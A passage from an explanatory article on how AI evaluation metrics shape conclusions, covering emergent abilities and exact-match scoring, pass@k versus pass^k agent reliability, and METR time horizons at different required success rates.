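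*p*ᵏ

Each step fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one succeeds, which has probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The same formulas apply to *k* attempts at one task. With *k* = 10 they give:

| Success rate *p* | All ten succeed | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0% | 10% |
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
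| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

While *p* rises from 1% to 50%, the at-least-once score goes from 10% to almost 100% and the all-correct score hardly moves. From 50% to 99% it is the other way round. (The all-correct formula also makes success fall as tasks get longer, if longer tasks have more steps.)

### Emergent abilities

The all-correct formula is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that larger models have but smaller models lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute,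 then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did clearly better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. They note that the question matters for safety, because a model that gained a dangerous ability this way would give no warning. Like Fogelson and colleagues' derivation, their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly with scale. The chance *p* of getting one token right then rises smoothly, but a test that requires an exact match on all *L* tokens of an answer gives a score of roughly *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, treating each digit as one token, this gives:

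| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right 40% of the time has a better than one in three chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

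Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and one that gave a point if the model assigned its highest probability to the right option. Because the second metric has a threshold, a model that raises the right option's probability from 10% to 30% still scores nothing if it gives a wrong option 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues could also create jumps on purpose. Image classifiers that improved smoothly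 seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match might hide gradual gains, and had found that loss on six tasks improved at model sizes where the scores stayed flat. They considered the explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. But multiple-choice scoring has a built-in threshold too, which answers part of that objection.

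One weakness of the argument is that it assumes errors on separate tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If a model always got either every digit right or every digit wrong, the share of fully correct answers would equal the share of correct digits, and a jump would appear in both. But GPT-3's exact-match accuracy on arithmetic fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if errors were independent, so the metric explains the jumps in those scores well.

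This shows that a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they don't claim models cannot have emergent abilities. The sudden rise is still real for users, even if the number of wrong digits changes smoothly. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so for them the software goes from useless to useful over a short range of *p*.

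### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain when models are scored by probability, so metrics do not explain every jump. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared the models by training loss because a small model trained for longer can match a bigger one. Models with equal loss scored about the same whatever their size.

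On eight of the sets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right option on the exam sets, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and found that it started rising just as late.

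Du and colleagues also used a second continuous metric, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but this meant little, because a model can halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning a single answer. A model that puts 100% on a random one of four options has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Du and colleagues found that models with a loss above 2.2 did no better than 0.75. This also weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the jumps in performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, since a smooth Brier curve shows smooth learning only where the score is already better than guessing.

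Du and colleagues checked the exam sets with continuous metrics, but they scored the maths problems only by exact match, so the metric could still explain the late start in maths. Scores also climbed gradually once they rose above the level of guessing, so the results support a late start that is hard to predict, but not a sudden leap.

Chance may explain other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add, using hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

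Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. The average score over many runs rises from about 31% to 56%. A developer who does only one run at each size could easily see 5% followed by 90% and report a breakthrough.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous loss. They also found two clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, after they reset its last layer 80 times and retrained it on news articles mixed with 10% MMLU questions. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one cluster scored near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The clusters therefore differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply in multiple-choice format.

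Stronger evidence of real thresholds comes from artificial tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard language model design, cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, whatever metric is used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly together. These results show that abrupt changes can happen, but they do not establish whether any particular jump in a large model was one.

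A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that some jumps were real, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation, where it finds discontinuities under continuous metrics as well. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the whole range of scores by the size of a typical step. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85/10 = 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. This criticism does not affect the 92% figure, because that came from a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand.

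Work on newer models suggests that both explanations are needed. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, gave a group of recent models problems whose answers had several fields. The share of answers with every field correct stayed near zero until a single model broke through, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. They also work out how far the number of fields delays a breakthrough:

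1. Suppose each field is wrong with probability *aλ*^(−*α*), where *λ* is the model's scale and *a* and *α* are constants.
2. When errors are rare, the chance of at least one error in *k* fields is about *k* times as large, *kaλ*^(−*α*).
3. To bring that back down to the error rate for a single field, *λ* must grow by a factor of *k*^(1/*α*).

With ten fields and *α* = 0.5, the model has to be 100 times larger. Alpay and Alakkad also show that letting a model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker can remove a jump that the metric created, but not a real gap in arithmetic ability.

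For developers who want early warning, the practical advice of Schaeffer and colleagues has held up better than the suggestion in their title. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a large experiment in which continuous metrics made five benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute.

### At least once and every time

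The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, attempts a task repeatedly. Evaluators call the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts pass@*k*, and the share solved in all *k* attempts pass^*k*. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced pass^*k*. It reserves pass@*k* for work such as programming, where an automatic test can identify the successful attempt.

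Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Automatic checks passed an attempt only if it left the company's records exactly as they should be. The model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, solved 11% every time, and had an average success rate of 52%, so its developer could truthfully headline any of these figures.

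For this kind of work, 89% would mislead a buyer. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so an office without Li and colleagues' checks would struggle to tell which of the 20 attempts had succeeded. The office also can't simply retry after the agent has refunded the wrong customer. The at-least-once score is more informative about a mathematician whose proofs a computer can check, or an attacker who can keep trying to get past a safeguard.

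Rankings can change with the score as well. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one of its two settings, the results were:

| Model | Solved at least once in 8 | Solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 80% | 32% |
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

Sol and Grok tie for first if one success per task is enough, but Sol solved eight tasks on every attempt and Grok solved only one. Opus comes last by one score and second by the other. Each of the 25 tasks is worth four percentage points, so Grok and Gemini differ by only one task in the middle column.

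### When tasks differ in difficulty

The two formulas usually give the wrong scores when *p* is an agent's average success rate, because they describe attempts at one task with one value of *p*, while a test contains both easy and hard tasks.

An average success rate of 50% is compatible with either of the following agents, or anything in between. Agent X has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Agent Y always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Over ten attempts, X solves 99.9% of tasks at least once and 0.1% every time, as the formulas predict, while Y scores 50% on both measures.

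Real agents lie well towards Y. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the early *τ-bench* result for GPT-4o, which solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight. *CORE-Bench* (2024) had an agent built on GPT-4o reproduce the results of scientific papers three times over. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-ran 87 tasks five times each with a Claude Sonnet model. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested an agent on 116 smartphone tasks from a benchmark called AndroidWorld, with three runs of each. The next table compares their every-time scores with the formula:

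| Agent and test | Attempts | Average success | Every time, by formula | Every time, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *τ-bench* shop tasks | 8 | 61% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, *CORE-Bench*, hard version | 3 | 22% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 19% | 0.03% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5, office tasks of Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld agent, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* | 3 | 98% | 94% | 94% |

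In the first four rows, the formula far underestimates how often a model succeeds on every attempt. It also overestimates how often a model succeeds at least once. From Sonnet's average, it predicts at least one success in five attempts on 66% of tasks, but Sonnet managed this on only 24 of the 87, or 28%. When the attempts at each task are independent, the formula always gives a lower bound on the every-time score and an upper bound on the at-least-once score, because averaging *p*ᵏ over easy and hard tasks gives at least as much as raising the average *p* to the power *k*.

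The AndroidWorld agent fits the formula because its failures, about seven in 348 runs, fell on seven different tasks. Failures were much more concentrated when *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of its analysis tasks. The model solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once and 31% every time, but it never solved any task in another group of 18. More attempts would probably do little for that second group.

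The remedy is to estimate each task separately and then average. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts at a task, *τ-bench* estimates its chance of succeeding *k* times running as the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *c*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 15/28, or 54%, for two attempts in a row and zero for eight in a row.

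Some researchers may prefer to raise the observed rate *c*/*n* to the power *k*, which gives a higher figure. A task that an agent solves 19 times out of 20 contributes 36% to the every-time score, even though the agent failed it once. The 10.93% that Li and colleagues report for Qwen3.8-27B does not correspond to a whole number of their 507 tasks, so it must be some such estimate rather than a count of tasks solved in all 20 attempts. Two "every time in 20" scores may therefore not be comparable.

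Clustering also affects tests that run each task only once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that about 78% of the variation in Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks, and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. Of the 24 tasks that Sonnet passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. A single run cannot distinguish the tasks it always passes from those it passes only sometimes. When the researchers re-ran tasks whose results varied, scores tended to fall on tasks recorded as successes and rise on those recorded as failures, and the changes cancelled out in the average. A benchmark's overall score can therefore be quite stable even if many of the individual successes would not reliably repeat.

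### How fast reliability has improved

In the best-known study of this question, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University found that newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files. Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA.

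This finding depends heavily on how the researchers define reliability. They wanted a measure that was separate from accuracy, and averaged three parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For the consistency of outcomes, a task with an observed success rate of *p* scores:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task has a consistency score of 1, and so does an agent that always fails. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. If a new model solves a task three times out of five that its predecessor never solved, average success rises by 60 percentage points while consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. A business that needs the task done is better off with the new model. We should expect some stagnation in consistency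 as models learn harder tasks, even if the number of tasks they solve every time is growing rapidly.

The parts of the average also changed at different rates. Agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better than before, while consistency remained low. Most models already coped well with technical faults and changed data formats, so those two scores had little room to rise, which limited how much the average could rise. The newest models also broke fewer rules, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately. They acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from accuracy is subjective, and that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.

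The every-time score gives a more favourable picture. In Li and colleagues' test, the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 32% of tasks on an average attempt. Its every-time score was therefore at most 32%, because the share of tasks an agent solves on every attempt can't exceed its average success rate. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the same tasks on all 20 attempts, so the every-time score rose by at least 15 points, while the average rose by 34.

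Progress on customer service tasks looks faster still. Alpay and Alakkad cite a score of 98% for GPT-5.5 on the telephone-company tasks of *τ-bench*'s successor. If that is an average over single attempts, the formula implies an every-time score of at least 85% over eight attempts. GPT-4o's was 25% on the original shop tasks in 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, and some of the gain may come from an easier test.

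The every-time score is also an all-or-nothing metric, so it can make steady improvement look sudden. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, its score for eight attempts would rise from 0.4% to 6% and then to 43%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses this by running two statistical tests on the same tasks. One checks whether the agent now succeeds every time on more tasks. The other checks whether the number of successes per task has risen, so an improvement from one success in three attempts to two still counts.

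## Task-length measures and the success rate they require

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which evaluators estimate that a model succeeds at a stated rate. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate.

The required success rate can also change which model leads. In the previous records listed by the forum writer tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon at 1 hour and 50 minutes, 18 minutes longer than that of OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus tied for the lead at 20 minutes, ahead of Grok 4.

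### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR with 170 tasks, most of them in software. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. METR works out a horizon in four steps:

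1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes, where an ordinary average would give 70. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
2. It runs the model on every task several times, and an automatic check passes or fails each run.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
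4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon for 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months.

A horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

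### Converting one success rate into another

Let *h* be the 50% horizon and *t* the length of a task. The slope *b* is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. METR's curve can then be written as:

log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50%. To find the horizon for another success rate *p*, set the left side to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and solve for *t*:

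*t* = *h* ÷ 2^(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*b*)

With an illustrative slope of 0.6, a task has to be ln(0.8/0.2)/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon for a model to reach 80% success. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real models. For 99% success, the task has to be 7.7 doublings shorter, which divides the horizon by about 200.

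The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a different curve, the half-life model, in which each minute of human working time in a task carries the same chance of failure. This is the formula for getting every step right, with minutes as the steps. An AI model that completes half of all 10-hour tasks would have a 93.3% chance of getting through each hour, because 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5. If *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, its success rate on tasks of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), so the horizon for a success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

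For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the two curves give:

| Required success rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.0 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 3.0 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

On either curve, a company that needs 99% reliability could give a model with a headline figure of ten hours only tasks that take a few minutes. The curves differ much more for tasks far longer than the horizon. On a 100-hour task, the logistic curve gives a 12% chance of success and the half-life model gives 0.1%. Only the 12% rate would be much use to someone who can try repeatedly and check the results.

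A constant failure rate within each task can still produce a curve close to METR's if the rate differs between tasks, because the easier tasks keep the average success rate up at long lengths, as they do over repeated attempts. Suppose the failure rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a few high ones. The average success rate is then exactly 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of *t*. METR's logistic fit is therefore no evidence against a constant failure rate within individual tasks.

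The choice of curve seems to matter little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems.

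### When the success rate changes the doubling time

The logistic conversion divides *h* by a number that depends only on the required success rate and the slope. If the slope stays the same, doubling the 50% horizon also doubles the horizons at 80% and 99%. All three therefore have the same doubling time and form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The half-life model has the same property because it has no separate slope to change.

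If the slope of the logistic curve does change, the lines stop being parallel. Here a model with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has three possible successors, all with a 20-hour horizon:

| Model | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 10 hours | 2.0 hours | 3.0 minutes |
| Successor with a flatter curve | 0.5 | 20 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.1 minutes |
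| Successor with the same slope | 0.6 | 20 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.9 minutes |
| Successor with a steeper curve | 0.8 | 20 hours | 6.0 hours | 22 minutes |

All three successors would support the headline that the time horizon had doubled. But for a user who needs 99% reliability, the first is worse than the original, while the third can handle tasks seven times as long as the original can.

METR's data give some support to a constant slope. In March 2026, METR compared many ways of fitting the curve by holding out groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. Predictions were best with a single slope for all models. This may only mean that there are too few data to measure each model's slope well, since a badly measured slope adds noise to the predictions.

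On its time horizons web page, METR notes that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. The similarity suggests that the slopes of the fitted curves haven't changed much so far. It is weaker evidence about 99% horizons, because each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR says this curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it is as good as before at shorter ones.

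### How firmly the data fix the numbers

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that few tasks were long enough to distinguish the best models.

In its March note, METR recalculated this model's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the record was strictly better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

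Fitting other reasonable curves in place of METR's lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. So the true gap between the two horizons is probably narrower for these models than in METR's published figures.

METR thinks the choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving those out usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from a handful of long research engineering tasks, including one where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time after Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

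METR also found that about 80% of individual human attempt times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

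Doubling times are more robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it cancels out when we compare models. An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. METR also said in its January note that it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had only estimated human times.

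Changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of models it had already tested. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the GPT-4 version. METR notes that the new doubling time is still within the old confidence interval.

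None of this data can support an estimate of the 99% horizon. In the January note, METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths. Even if a model passed all 300, that would only just rule out a failure rate above 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of them impossible, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. The 3.0 and 8.7 minutes in the earlier table come from assumed curves, and no one has measured which is closer. Yet METR says that some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

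### Equal multiples of task length

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to test whether both increases add the same difficulty for AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a single curve for all models and let its slope vary.

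Their curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took people 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that took 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Suppose a model completes 50% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is two minutes. If the next model does only five percentage points better at both lengths, its horizon is 30 minutes, a fifteenfold increase.

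The flat stretch also affects comparisons between horizons at different success rates. GPT-5's 50% horizon, at 2 hours 17 minutes, had already passed it, but its 80% horizon, at 25 minutes, was still inside it. A horizon should grow unusually fast while it crosses the flat stretch, and the 80% horizon crosses later than the 50% horizon. Their doubling times could therefore differ for a while even if all models had the same slope.

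Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from around the time of GPT-4. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier figures more than the latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each model's ability directly, on a log-odds scale like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may track general ability on these tasks more accurately than it tracks hours and minutes. They warn that longer tasks could bring another flat stretch, or a steep one, and that a straight-line fit would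 not reveal it.

### A standard set by human testers

A fixed success rate can be higher than people achieve on long tasks. METR's testers often failed at these, and a curve fitted to their results implies that they would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. A human-relative horizon uses the testers' own success rate instead. It is the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than they are, found where the model's fitted curve crosses theirs.

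GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. On data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

Much of that speed arises because the lines for the model and the testers are nearly parallel, so a small change in slope moves their crossing point a long way. Suppose that on one-minute tasks a model's log-odds of success are 2 higher than the testers', and that its log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length while theirs fall by 0.4. The model loses 0.2 of its lead with each doubling, so the lines cross after ten doublings, at about 17 hours. If the next model starts with the same lead but its log-odds fall by 0.5 per doubling, the lines cross after 20 doublings, at about two years, which is a horizon roughly a thousand times longer.

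In the real data, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It falls to 36 minutes if we assume that better-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks. That assumption is plausible, since METR says in its January note that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It is sensible to want a comparison with people, but METR's human data are too weak to give this horizon a meaningful value or growth rate.

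### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too short for the best models. No task took people longer than about 30 hours, and METR warned on its web page that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

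Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time in the original paper.

A task length of "about a working week" means little without a success rate. If 40 hours is the 50% horizon, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 8 hours at 80% success and 12 minutes at 99%. If 40 hours is the 80% horizon, the same slope gives a 50% horizon of about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

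Performance also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America describes two tests that required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can't check the quality of such work automatically, so it is harder to train models to do it.

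Earlier work by METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A change of field can therefore affect a horizon much more than raising the required success rate from 50% to 80%.

### Horizons measured inside companies

OpenAI and Google have published 80% horizons based on their internal work, and Naam argues that these figures undermine METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it. The ratios Naam gives imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam infers from the Epoch Capabilities Index that the best model available on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. The smaller ratios already mentioned, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, use the inferred horizons of the models that the two companies had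 tested, which were between six and seven hours.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Naam lists three objections to this argument: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

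The first has some merit. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, although no task in METR's older suite took longer than about 30 hours. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be only about 8 hours. That is still 40 times OpenAI's internal figure, so errors in converting index scores to horizons can't explain most of the gap.

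The 133-fold difference compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's, so a large lead for Anthropic could explain part of it. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's internal results with scores for the same models.

Impossible tasks could have a surprisingly large effect. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that people could complete every task in their suite, but ordinary work includes requests that no one could fulfil, perhaps because a file is missing or the goal makes no sense. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 on tasks that are possible, and that a certain share of all tasks are impossible whatever their length:

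| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% overall | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.0 hours |
| 15% | 94% | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 99% | 4 minutes |
| More than 20% | over 100% | none |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be about 32 times shorter, which would account for nearly all of the gap at OpenAI. The 50% horizon would fall by less than half, to about 5.7 hours, so a comparison at 50% would be a good test of this objection. The internal figure would be the right one for judging how much time a company loses to failed requests, whether or not anyone could have fulfilled them, but it would be a poor measure of the model's ability.

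Some of the gap could also come from who was timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on software fixes from METR's own work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths are mostly the times of people new to the task. If OpenAI timed its tasks by staff who knew the code, its task lengths would be much shorter for the same work, and this alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

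These explanations weaken Naam's claim that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do, since the internal figures may measure different tasks and time them differently. They do less to answer the claim about growth, because a constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant ratio between contractors' and staff's task times, would lower the internal horizon without changing its doubling time. Slower growth needs another cause, such as employees giving better models messier work, or real progress on everyday tasks lagging behind progress on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures from June to October cover only about one doubling at the pace reported for METR's chart, too short a period to tell these causes apart.

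## How the metric shapes a capability forecast

Most capability forecasts extend a series of past results by assuming that the recent rate of change will continue. The forecaster has to choose the scale on which that rate stays constant, and this choice alone can move a predicted date by years.

### One series and three dates

Suppose a system scores 60%, 80% and 90% on a test in successive years, and a buyer wants to know when it will reach 99%. Extending the average yearly change gives three answers:

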